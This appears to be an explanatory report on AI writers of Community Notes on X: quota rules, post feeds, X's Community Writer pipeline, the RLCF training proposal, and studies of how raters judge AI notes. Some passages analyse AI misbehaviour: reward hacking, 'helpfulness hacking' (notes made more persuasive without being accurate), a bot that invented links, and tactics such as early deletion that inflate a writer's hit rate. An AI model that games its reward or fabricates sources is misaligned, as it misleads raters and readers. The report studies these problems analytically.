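Under these rules, an AI writer has to do much better than the average human to write more than a few notes a day. Among human notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. Multiplying that by 300 gives a limit of about four notes a day, which the minimum would raise to five.

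The quota strongly favours writers that can predict what raters will approve. Suppose a writer drafts 400 notes a day. If it could submit them all, 40 more would end up Helpful than Not Helpful. Its hit rate is therefore 10%, which limits it to 50 submissions and a gain of about 5 net Helpful notes a day. Suppose it then learns to predict raters' reactions well enough to discard half its drafts while reducing that margin only from 40 to 36. The remaining 200 drafts have a hit rate of 18%, which raises its limit to 380 notes a day. It can then submit all 200 and gain 36 net Helpful notes a day, about seven times as many as before, even though its writing has not improved.

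A writer can also raise its limit by deleting notes before raters judge them Not Helpful. A deleted note still uses up part of the day's allowance and counts in the total, but it no longer counts as a Not Helpful note. A writer with 15 Helpful notes and 5 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%. If it had deleted those five before raters reached a verdict, its rate would be 15% and its limit 200 instead of 50. Deletion also saves raters from spending time on notes they would have judged Not Helpful.

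X's developer documentation does not fully match these rules. As of November 2026, X still tells developers in its quick-start guide to submit every note in test mode, although its *Create a Community Note* page explains how to submit a real one. The instruction is probably left over from the start of the pilot. The API overview also lists a limit of 250 submission requests a day, half the quota's maximum of 500. If X enforces both limits, a hit rate above about 16% brings no further increase in daily submissions.

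### Where the posts come from

AI writers can choose only from feeds of posts that users have flagged in some way. The clearest signal is a formal request, which any user with a verified phone number can make from a post's menu. According to X's 2024 help page *Request a Community Note*, users start with five requests a day and get more or fewer depending on whether their requests lead to helpful notes. X also counts indirect signals, such as a reply asking Grok whether a post is true.

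Miller and colleagues describe four feeds. The last column of the table shows how many of the posts with a human-written Helpful note appeared in each feed, as a measure of how much noteworthy material the feed captures.

| Feed | Posts per day | Signal required | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests, strongest demand | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
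| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A post normally enters the XXL feed first and reaches the smaller ones as more people flag it. Waiting for more flags filters out posts that need no note. The Small feed has about a third as many noteworthy posts as the XXL feed but less than a fiftieth as many posts overall, so a post in it is about 19 times as likely to be noteworthy. But the median post in the Small feed is already 10 hours old, and by that age a typical post has had more than half its reposts.

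New writers must start with the Small feed. To use the Large and XL feeds, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of its notes rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires 100 net Helpful notes in the last 90 days. A writer whose hit rate stayed at 5% could not reach that total, because 15 notes a day for 90 days would earn it only about 67.

AI writers other than X's own submit 64% of their notes from the Small feed and 31% from the Large one, so most of their notes arrive late. This puts them at a disadvantage in any comparison with humans, who can write about a post as soon as they see it.

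Requests are also only a rough guide to which posts a note can correct. In *What X surfaces to AI Note Writers*, Alex Mahadevan classified the posts that X had sent to a bot he built at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. He found that 23.3% contained no factual claim, only sarcasm, vague reactions or emotion, and that 27.3% were about US politics, much of it opinion.

### Building a writer under these rules

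Independent developers have put much of their effort into deciding when not to submit a note. Nathan Young (nathanpmyoung), who built the first AI writer to get a note displayed, described it in *World's First AI Community Note*. The bot sent each requested post to Perplexity, an AI search service, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write a note from the results. Claude then checked that the linked page supported the note. After the bot had produced too many mediocre notes and X had begun limiting how often it could post, Young added filters to remove notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agreed with the post, and notes claiming that something had not happened. Notes of the last kind were a persistent problem because the model tended to write them on the basis of a few search results.

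Young also told the model not to call a post false. In one of his examples, a post suggested that President Trump had died. The bad note called the rumours false, while the good one reported only that Trump had been seen golfing on 29 August 2025, with a link to the source. The good note makes a more limited claim and gives readers who believed the post less to resent. The prompt in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* explicitly instructs the model to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve as helpful, and forbids claims the evidence doesn't support.

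Mahadevan's bot covers only US politics. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, he publishes its decisions, most of which are not to write a note. A cheap model discards posts on other subjects, and the bot then looks for fact-checks and primary sources. A stronger model writes a note only if the evidence directly addresses the claim. An earlier version invented links, so the software now adds them from the search results and rejects any draft that contains a link written by the model.

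He expects raters to find few of its notes helpful, and some evidence supports him. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 posts on which users had requested notes, and Mahadevan quotes their finding that political posts had 28.4% lower odds of receiving one. The quota doesn't adjust for the difficulty of a subject, so a writer can raise its hit rate and earn a larger quota by switching from politics to easier topics, even if its political notes were accurate.

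## X's own AI writer and its training on community ratings

Under X's quota, an AI writer gains most by predicting which notes raters will approve. Its operator can use these predictions to discard weak drafts, or can train the language model to write notes that raters are likely to approve. Li and colleagues proposed the training approach in 2025 and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). X has since trained a Grok model on Community Notes data and made it part of the Community Writer, the largest AI note writer on the platform.

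### Turning ratings into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program assigns each a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chatbot developers often derive the reward from human feedback. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Li and colleagues point out that these comparisons are simple and often come from a small group of people.

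RLCF would use Community Notes ratings instead. A reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how different types of raters would rate a draft. A program would then combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, much as the simulated jury does for Supernotes, and that score would be the reward.

The choice of reward changes what the model learns. In the invented example from earlier, $\mu$ is 0.2, rater intercepts are 0 and rater factors are +1 or −1. A pointed draft with a predicted average rating of 0.9 from "+" raters and 0.3 from "−" raters has a helpfulness score of 0.4. A more careful draft with a predicted average of 0.7 from both sides scores 0.5. If 80% of raters are on the "+" side, the pointed draft has the higher average rating, 0.78 against 0.70. Training on average approval would therefore make the model more pointed, while RLCF would make it more careful.

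### Training compared with picking the best draft

Picking the best of 100 drafts relies on the same kind of prediction but leaves the language model unchanged. Each new post needs another 100 drafts, and the winner is always one that the untrained model might have written. Training takes a lot of computation once, but afterwards even a single draft reflects the reward.

Training can also change the mix of drafts much more than picking the best of $N$ drafts can. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence between the new mix and the original. Picking the best of $N$ produces a divergence of at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 for 100 drafts. A divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 drafts per post, whereas a training run can reach it by continuing for longer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any method can achieve at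 a given divergence, and in its experiments picking the best of $N$ came close to that limit throughout.

A short distance also protects against errors in the reward, which is only a prediction. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. A batch of 100 drafts has about a 1% chance of including it. In a training run, however, the phrase may become slightly more common each time it is rewarded, until it appears in every note. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced it. The RLCF reward doesn't measure accuracy directly, and Li and colleagues worry about a version of reward hacking they call "helpfulness hacking", in which notes become more persuasive without being accurate.

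### Why the notes would turn bland

Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum". One reason is how the scoring formula treats sharp phrases. A phrase that pleases one side as much as it annoys the other changes the note factor but not the helpfulness score. If it annoys one side more than it pleases the other, the helpfulness score falls, so removing the phrase is safer.

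Training can then turn a slight advantage into near-uniformity. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the untrained model writes draft $y$, $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability after training and $r(y)$ is the reward.

Suppose half of the untrained model's drafts are bland, with an average predicted score of 0.52, and half are more specific, with an average of 0.50. Scores vary equally within each group. If $\beta$ is 0.005, training multiplies the odds of a bland draft by $e^{0.02/0.005} = e^4$, or about 55, so 98% of the trained model's notes are bland. The 0.02 gap between the groups is much smaller than the Supernotes predictor's average error of 0.09. Picking the best of 100 drafts also favors bland ones, but less strongly.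 If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a specific draft is still picked about one time in four.

The process could also reinforce itself. Once the model stops writing specific notes, raters can't rate such notes from it, so the next reward model has less evidence that people like them. Notes by human volunteers provide some of that evidence, but Li and colleagues fear that large amounts of smooth machine prose could devalue more expressive human writing.

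As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose rewarding novelty as well as predicted helpfulness. A draft would earn extra reward for an unusual style, or for framing or researching the subject differently, and the model could learn such approaches from human notes. They give no formula, but the simplest would add a weighted measure of novelty to the predicted score. If the weight is too small, the notes will stay bland, and if it is too large, the model will be rewarded for being odd. A reward model is also least reliable on styles it has rarely seen, so testing a new style takes real ratings, which are already scarce.

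*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) later used the name RLCF for a different system, in which a preference model learns from citations to predict which of two items the research community received better. Citations measure total popularity with no correction for viewpoint, so this doesn't test the bridging reward Li and colleagues intended. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a note writer on predicted cross-viewpoint scores and compares it with the same model before training.

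### How the Community Writer picks its posts

The Community Writer comes closest to RLCF in practice. SpaceXAI, the company whose staff run Community Notes, has released the writer's code as open source. The writer runs outside the company's internal infrastructure and uses the same interface, entry test and quota as other AI writers. Miller and colleagues paused updates to its code, models and feeds from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure a stable system.

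X's AI writer starts by fetching posts from X's four feeds and putting them in queues. It prioritizes posts from the smaller feeds, which have more requests behind them, and posts that look likely to earn a Helpful note. Within each queue the newest post goes first, so the writer can still respond quickly to new posts when a backlog builds up.

A small neural network called the Notable Post Model estimates each post's chances. Its inputs include likes, reposts, replies and views, adjusted for the post's age and reach. It also uses the author's follower count and history of receiving notes, whether the account is a known parody, and a numerical summary of the post's text. The Community Writer records these inputs each time a post appears in a feed, so the model can train on the values from that moment, not on later figures that would reveal which posts went viral.

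The model learns to predict whether a post will receive a Helpful note from any writer, not whether the post is misleading. A false post that few people see is unlikely to receive one because its note will probably never collect 10 ratings. A false post is also unlikely to receive one if its subject divides raters too sharply. DiResta describes viral claims of a rigged ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral race, on which human and AI writers proposed notes but none reached Helpful status. In the training data, a false post whose notes all fail has the same label as a post that needed no note.

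### Two writers, and what X has disclosed about their training

Posts that pass go to two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok. Both can reason at length before answering, search the web and X, open links, and look at images and video. Either can decline to write a note if the post needs no context or good sources are lacking.

Grok 4.20 is a general model that works from a long prompt. The prompt tells it to consider whether the post is misleading, whether any error is serious enough for readers to value a correction, and how to make the note convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. CN Grok is a custom version with extra training on Community Notes data, so its prompt can be much shorter. That prompt contains the post, a brief description of a good note, and the sources users most often suggested when requesting a note.

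ClaimOpinion, the scoring model from X's entry test, picks each model's best draft. If both drafts pass the filters, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit Grok 4.20's. Raters can then judge a specially trained model against a general one, which would help test the training, but Miller and colleagues don't report how the two compare.

They say little about the training itself. It takes place after the model's general training, aims to improve "research, judgment, and presentation", and uses information about what people found helpful in the past. They don't say how much data X used, which training algorithm it chose, or what served as the reward, if there was one. The description is consistent with simply training CN Grok to imitate notes that became Helpful, with reinforcement learning using a model that predicts a note's final status, or with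 the full RLCF method, which uses separate predictions for different kinds of raters.

CN Grok's training may be linked to RLCF, since Miller and two of his co-authors, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, also signed the original RLCF proposal. But nothing published shows whether CN Grok's reward includes bridging or novelty. The open-source release contains the prompts for the Grok models and the training code for the smaller models that choose posts and delete notes, so outsiders can retrace most of the pipeline but not how CN Grok was trained to write. X's terms also forbid using its interface or content to fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, so other operators may not be allowed to train a writer this way.

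### Four filters

The Community Writer runs its drafts through filters that Miller and colleagues call rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model, trained further on Community Notes data. It has the same research tools as the writers and predicts whether a note will reach Helpful status. The Community Writer samples this prediction five times and applies a looser threshold when more users have asked for a note.

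The Recent Context Rejector screens out drafts that repeat recent mistakes. Its prompt contains the 100 latest notes that succeeded and the 100 latest that raters judged Not Helpful or that the Community Writer deleted because of poor ratings. X publishes note outcomes with a 48-hour delay, so the examples all come from the Community Writer's own notes. The prompt instructs the model to reject a draft only if it matches a specific pattern in the failures. The filter adapts to changes in raters' mood or the news within hours, without retraining.

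The Screenshot Rejector checks a note's sources when the post has pictures or video. It receives high-resolution screenshots of the post and every linked page, with several frames from any video. If the note claims that a photograph is old, the source must show that exact photograph. The screenshots address a gap in Supernotes, whose models received only text. The Screenshot Rejector is the only one of the four whose main task is to compare a note with its sources, and it doesn't run on text-only posts.

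A draft that fails the screenshot check gets three more checks and must pass all of them. This helps good drafts far more than bad ones. If a good draft has a 90% chance of passing any single check and a bad one has a 30% chance, the second round raises their overall chances to 97% and 32%. These figures assume that errors in the checks are independent, which is probably not quite true for repeated runs of one model.

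The Revision Rejector applies when the Community Writer has already published a note on the post. The new version has to add a claim, a better source or a stronger argument, or make the note shorter or more accurate. The filter's score is also adjusted for how similar the texts are, so that raters don't have to judge nearly the same note twice.

### Second attempts and early deletion

A post that the writer handles within 45 minutes of publication may not have attracted much attention yet. The Retry Queue brings it back 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources and the Notable Post Model has more data. The Revision Queues are for posts that already have a note from the Community Writer. The writer drafts again one hour and three hours after publishing that note if it still isn't rated Helpful.

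After posting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every 60 seconds. A Deletion Model estimates the note's chance of still becoming Helpful and removes the note if that chance is low. The model applies a standard threshold to notes with five or more ratings, but deletes those with three or four only if it is highly confident.

The Deletion Model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns weighted inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the counts of each kind of rating and the reasons raters ticked, split into the three viewpoint groups that X reports to successful AI writers. Three rejections from one side can therefore lead to a different prediction than three from across the spectrum. Miller and colleagues trained the model on snapshots from up to ten points within a note's first 30 ratings to prepare it for early decisions.

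Its accuracy improves as ratings come in, so decisions after three ratings are the least reliable. They also give the first raters a lot of influence. Once the Community Writer deletes a note, nobody can learn whether later raters would have judged it helpful.

### What happened to 682,889 posts

The table shows how many posts reached each stage of the pipeline over the four weeks in June. The last column shows how many received a Helpful note from that attempt.

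| Feed or queue | Posts received | Passed the Notable Post Model | Drafted | Note submitted | Note became Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Retry | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revision | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |

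In XXL, the largest feed, the Notable Post Model dropped 83% of the posts but kept about three quarters of those on which a human volunteer's note became Helpful. The writers then produced a draft for 66% of the remaining posts, and 12% of the posts with a draft received a submitted note. Of the 8,981 posts with a submitted note, 946 got a Helpful one, or about one in 722 of the posts that entered the feed.

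Software screened out most posts in the XXL feed, and contributors received a note to rate on only 1.3% of them. Their ratings decided which of those notes appeared in public. Contributors could still write their own notes on the other posts.

The filters keep the success rate fairly steady even though the feeds differ greatly in quality. In the Small feed, where the Notable Post Model is switched off, 10.5% of posts with a submitted note got a Helpful one. The rate was the same in the XXL feed because the Community Writer requires higher scores for drafts when fewer users have asked for a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 13.07% of an independent writer's notes became Helpful, a somewhat better result, but that writer worked earlier, on other posts and at a much smaller scale.

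Second attempts, made through the Retry and Revision Queues, led to only 136 Helpful notes, compared with about 3,500 from first attempts. When revising, the writers drafted again for almost 36,000 posts but submitted a new note for fewer than 4% of them.

The Community Writer submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day across all feeds and queues. This is far above the quota for a single account, so it needs several. Miller and colleagues give a different reason for the multiple accounts, which is to test new features without disturbing the main system.

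The large feeds also make the writer faster, because posts reach them sooner. Excluding deleted notes, the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one.

### How the writer saves ratings

Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the Helpful ones while using 22% of contributors' ratings. All other writers, human and AI, produced 48% of the Helpful notes with 78% of the ratings. The Community Writer therefore got about 3.8 times as many Helpful notes per rating:

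$$\frac{52/22}{48/78} \approx 3.8$$

The Community Writer produced 3.8 times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined, for two reasons. Its notes became Helpful 1.56 times as often (52/41 against 48/59). They also received 41% as many ratings each on average (22/41 against 78/59), which multiplies the number of Helpful notes per rating by a further 2.46. The larger part of the advantage therefore comes from using fewer ratings per note.

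Deleting failing notes early is one way to use fewer ratings. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 10 become Helpful after 40 ratings each and 90 fail after 20 ratings each. That takes 2,200 ratings, or 220 per Helpful note. If the writer instead spots 60 of the failures after five ratings each and deletes them, the total falls to 1,300, or 130 per Helpful note. The same 100 notes then produce about 70% more Helpful notes per rating.

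Deletion can raise the yield per rating even when the writer deletes too many notes. If it also deletes two of the ten notes that would have succeeded, after five ratings each, it uses 1,230 ratings for eight Helpful notes, or 154 ratings per Helpful note. Contributors waste less effort than they did without deletion, but the public sees two fewer notes. Whether that loss matters depends on whether contributors use the freed ratings on other notes or simply rate less.

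The published totals don't show how much of the factor of 2.46 comes from deletion, and other causes may also contribute. X's rating notifications prioritize notes by "top writers", contributors with a record of success, which draws more ratings to some of the competing notes. Helpful notes also keep receiving ratings after they appear in public, so a few famous notes by volunteers could account for many of the ratings. De, Slaughter and colleagues found a similar gap for AI writers in general between February and May 2026. AI-written notes had an average of 33 raters (median 12), and human-written notes had an average of 76 (median 23). The difference in medians suggests that a few famous notes aren't the whole explanation.

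Miller and colleagues also measure how often a contributor's rating goes to a note that becomes Helpful. This was true of 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes and 17% of ratings on notes by top human writers. The gap is smaller than the factor of 3.8 partly because the comparison group is stronger, made up of the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records. The measure also counts ratings rather than notes, so a Helpful note with 500 ratings counts far more than one with 20. Miller and colleagues think contributors enjoy seeing a note they rated go public and so may stay longer, but they have not tested this.

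Deletion also makes a writer's share of Not Helpful notes misleadingly low. To account for this, Miller and colleagues count deleted and Not Helpful notes together as "low quality" and simulate the Deletion Model's effect on other writers' notes.

### Collaborative notes

Collaborative Notes use poor ratings to rewrite a note rather than discard it, as early deletion does. At first, only top writers could start a Collaborative Note, by requesting a note on a post, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

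De, Slaughter and colleagues describe the process. After a request, the system gathers the post, its comments and media, and any existing notes, and Grok writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model. The system makes up to ten attempts. Contributors then rate the published draft as usual and can suggest changes in their own words. The scoring program needs at least five ratings to run.

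Before updating a note, the system checks whether the story has changed, whether any suggestion is worth adopting and whether the new text would be meaningfully different. It readily replaces Not Helpful drafts but rarely changes a Helpful one unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. People learn whether the system accepted their suggestions. Each new version counts as a separate note, and the status locks after two weeks without changes.

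That rule partly explains the feature's low success rate. Since each new version is a new note, it starts with no ratings, and the penalty on notes with few ratings applies again. Only 22% of people who rated a first version also rated the fifth. De, Slaughter and colleagues propose carrying over some of the evidence from earlier versions. The program could measure how much opinion had shifted among people who rated two versions, and adjust the old ratings accordingly.

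Many suggestions offered little that a model could use. De, Slaughter and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 10,458 of them by purpose. About 40% challenged a claim, 21% argued about whether the post needed a note, 16% asked for more context, and another 5% objected to the use of AI in Community Notes. Nearly half of the suggestions gave neither a link nor a checkable claim. The system adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editorial suggestions, but only 1% of value judgments and few of the objections to AI.

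Later versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. Some of this improvement is probably regression to the mean. The system mainly replaces drafts with poor scores, and a score that is low partly by bad luck tends to be higher the next time, even if the text is no better. Comparing the first version with the best one adds the same upward bias as picking the highest of 100 predicted scores.

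Comparing types of suggestion across just 285 revisions gives some further evidence that the content of a suggestion matters. Scores rose by about 0.085 more when the system had adopted a challenge to a claim, and by about 0.034 less when a suggestion came from someone at the far end of the viewpoint scale. An extra 0.085 could make a note just below the 0.40 threshold visible to the public.

The feature reaches posts that other writers miss. Of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other proposed note. These posts may also be harder, which would make the comparison with ordinary notes less fair.

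Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature is also a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback", and that X might extend suggestions to other AI writers. A suggestion, the revision it prompted and the ratings before and after would give a model much more to learn from than a single verdict. But the people providing this feedback had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarised. A model trained on their suggestions would learn mainly from experienced contributors, so X would still need a broader group of raters to check whether its notes appeal to everyone else.

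## How human raters have judged AI-written notes

Two studies of X's public data reach opposite results on whether AI-written notes become Helpful more often than human notes. R Street found that 18.0% of the AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT studied a single AI writer during three of those months. They found that 13.07% of its notes became Helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes on the same set of posts. The difference seems to come mostly from which posts the notes were about and how many ratings the notes received.

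### A field test on X

Li and Bakker built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It handled each post in four steps:

1. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. Its prompt asked for sources from the left, centre and right. It also asked who had written the post and how people had replied, which can reveal a joke.
2. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note. It judged that 29.0% of posts didn't, and found too little evidence on another 6.9%.
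3. GPT-5 mini wrote the note from the evidence that Grok had found.
4. Software checked the links, the length and the ClaimOpinion score, and submitted the notes that passed.

The writer had no access to other notes or ratings on a post, so it couldn't use volunteers' work as Supernotes do. Both models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what a current writer could do.

The software also seems to have skipped some posts that deserved a note. Volunteers later wrote Helpful notes on 7.8% of the posts it judged not to need one, and on 12.2% of the posts for which it found too little evidence. The second figure is almost as high as the success rate of the software's own notes. Volunteers wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it had skipped for lack of evidence, but on only 33% of the political ones. The software apparently failed to find evidence that was available, at least on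 sports.

The budget for AI models limited the test to 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers also wrote 1,332 notes on about half of these posts, and the rest had notes only from the AI writer. The analysis uses 108,169 ratings by 42,521 contributors and leaves out notes by other AI writers.

Li and Bakker have close ties to the Community Notes team. Both signed the 2025 proposal for AI note writing alongside Miller, Coleman and Baxter of X, and Bakker wrote the Supernotes paper with Baxter and others. They thank the same three X employees for discussions about AI fact-checking. They were also testing a system they had built, but they have published their code, and anyone can download the ratings from X.

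### Late notes and few ratings

A smaller share of AI notes than human notes became Helpful, but a smaller share also became Not Helpful (1.12%, compared with 4.13%). The average helpfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.25 for AI notes and 0.24 for human notes.

Timing put the AI notes at a disadvantage because AI writers have to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes stay visible to raters for longer and rank higher in the interface, so they get more ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings, and the median human note had 51. A note effectively needs 10 ratings to become Helpful, and 30% of the AI notes had fewer than that, compared with 14% of the human notes.

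X's penalty on notes with few ratings also lowered the AI notes' scores more. If the penalty has the same effect as adding five imaginary raters, as in the earlier example, it lowers the score of a note with 22 ratings by 19% and the score of a note with 51 ratings by 9%.

Li and Bakker checked this explanation by comparing only notes with a minimum number of ratings, and then by comparing AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post:

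| Notes compared | AI: Helpful | Human: Helpful | AI: Not Helpful | Human: Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

The gap closes when only notes with at least 30 ratings are compared, but this check favours the AI notes. It drops 58% of them and only 36% of the human notes, so the remaining AI notes are a more select group. A note also gains ratings after it becomes Helpful and goes public, so a high count is partly a result of having become Helpful.

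The comparison by time is fairer because its AI and human notes received similar numbers of ratings, with medians of 54 and 57. The AI notes became Helpful about as often as the human notes and Not Helpful about a third as often. But with only 190 AI notes and 215 human notes, the true difference in Helpful rates could be several percentage points in either direction.

Lateness therefore explains most of the AI writer's poor raw result. It is not evidence that the notes were poor, but it meant readers got fewer of them than their quality might have justified.

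### Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right

Li and Bakker modelled individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1, because an average across all raters can't show whether both political sides approve of a note. Their model predicts each rating from whether a human or an AI wrote the note and from the rater factor $f$, which is negative for raters on the left and positive for raters on the right. It also allows for some raters being more generous and some notes being better than others.

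The AI advantage is the predicted rating of an AI note minus that of a human note. It comes to

$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The middle term makes the advantage smaller on the right than on the left, and the last term shrinks it toward both extremes:

| Rater factor | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advantage | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

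Setting the formula to zero gives the points where the advantage ends:

$$f = \frac{-0.087 \pm \sqrt{0.087^2 + 4 \times 0.190 \times 0.104}}{2 \times 0.190}$$

The advantage of AI notes over human notes falls to zero for raters at about −1.00 on the left and +0.55 on the right. Raters in the centre rate AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and the advantage peaks at 0.11 on the moderate left. Raters to the right of +0.55 prefer the human notes. The crossing points depend partly on the choice of a quadratic curve, which makes the advantage fall increasingly fast toward the extremes.

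A second version of the model avoids that assumption by sorting raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups, with boundaries at −0.15 and +0.15. The advantage is about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, which could be due to chance.

The plain averages look better for the AI writer. On the average AI note, 73.1% of right-leaning raters' ratings were Helpful, compared with 67.5% on the average human note. The figures were 89.6% and 76.8% for neutral raters, and 79.6% and 68.1% for left-leaning ones. But these averages give every note equal weight, even if only one or two people from a group rated it, and they don't adjust for how generous those people usually are. The model accounts for both, which probably explains why the gap among right-leaning raters falls from almost six points to about one.

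Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get more positive ratings from raters of different political viewpoints. Their evidence is strong for the left and centre, but for the right it supports only the weaker claim that right-leaning raters as a group like AI notes about as much as human ones, while those furthest to the right like them less. Even so, bridging rewards a writer that gains support on one side without losing any on the other.

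The uneven advantage reduces the gain in the helpfulness score, which is the approval that a straight line predicts for someone in the middle of the viewpoint scale. If half of a post's raters have a factor of −0.5 and half have +0.5, the AI note leads by 0.100 on the left and 0.013 on the right, so the line predicts a lead of about 0.06 in the middle, compared with the 0.10 that actual centrists would give it. If the raters are at −0.75 and +0.75, the predicted lead disappears. By this model, AI notes have little or no advantage on posts that attract only committed partisans.

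### When the same people rate both notes

Different people usually rate the AI note and the human note on the same post, and a model can only partly correct for that. Li and Bakker therefore recomputed the helpfulness scores using only ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. These contributors resembled other raters in viewpoint and generosity.

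The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. After adjustment for differences between posts, the AI notes led by 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to be displayed. The recalculation can't show whether this lead gets more notes displayed. With about eight ratings per note, only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes reached Helpful, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

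Li and Bakker also looked at 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of cases, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. Excluding ties, the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of cases.

This is a much narrower win than the 75.2% for Supernotes in the laboratory. Supernotes benefited from volunteers' notes and a simulated jury, and participants had to choose between two unlabelled texts. Raters on X see an AI label, which may lead some to mark notes down on principle and others to trust them more. Neither the field study nor R Street's study can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

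The AI notes' lead also depends on how one counts posts. Li and Bakker paired each AI note with every human note on the same post and compared the scores that X's program had given them. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs, but a post with five human notes counts five times in that figure. When every post counts equally, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.8% to 50.1%. AI notes must therefore have done better on posts with many human notes than on posts with only one or two.

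These platform scores still include the penalty for arriving late, so 46.4% probably understates the quality of the AI notes. Still, the comparison shows that their advantage is modest, and a reader could not count on the AI note being the better one on a typical post.

### What raters praised and criticised

The table shows how often raters ticked certain reasons in the field study and in R Street's data on all AI writers. The first two rows are shares of favourable ratings and the last three are shares of unfavourable ones.

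| Reason | Field study: AI | Field study: human | All of X: AI | All of X: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The field study averages the shares post by post, while R Street pools all ratings, so their figures differ. In both, raters found AI notes better sourced and less partisan than human notes, but more often thought that the post needed no note. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

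The last row shows shares of unfavourable ratings, which AI notes receive less often than human notes, so it can make the difference in "not needed" ratings look larger than it is. In R Street's data, 31.8% of ratings on AI notes were Not Helpful, and 50.6% of these had the "not needed" tag. That is 16.1% of all ratings on AI notes, compared with 15.0% for human notes. The difference in tone is more important, as raters called a note argumentative or biased in 6.7% of all ratings on AI notes and 11.8% on human notes.

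The complaint about unneeded notes still points to a real weakness. Li and Bakker found that their AI note writer sometimes took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally, although its prompts told it to check for them. R Street describes a joke post that received an AI note correctly identifying the origin of a meme character.

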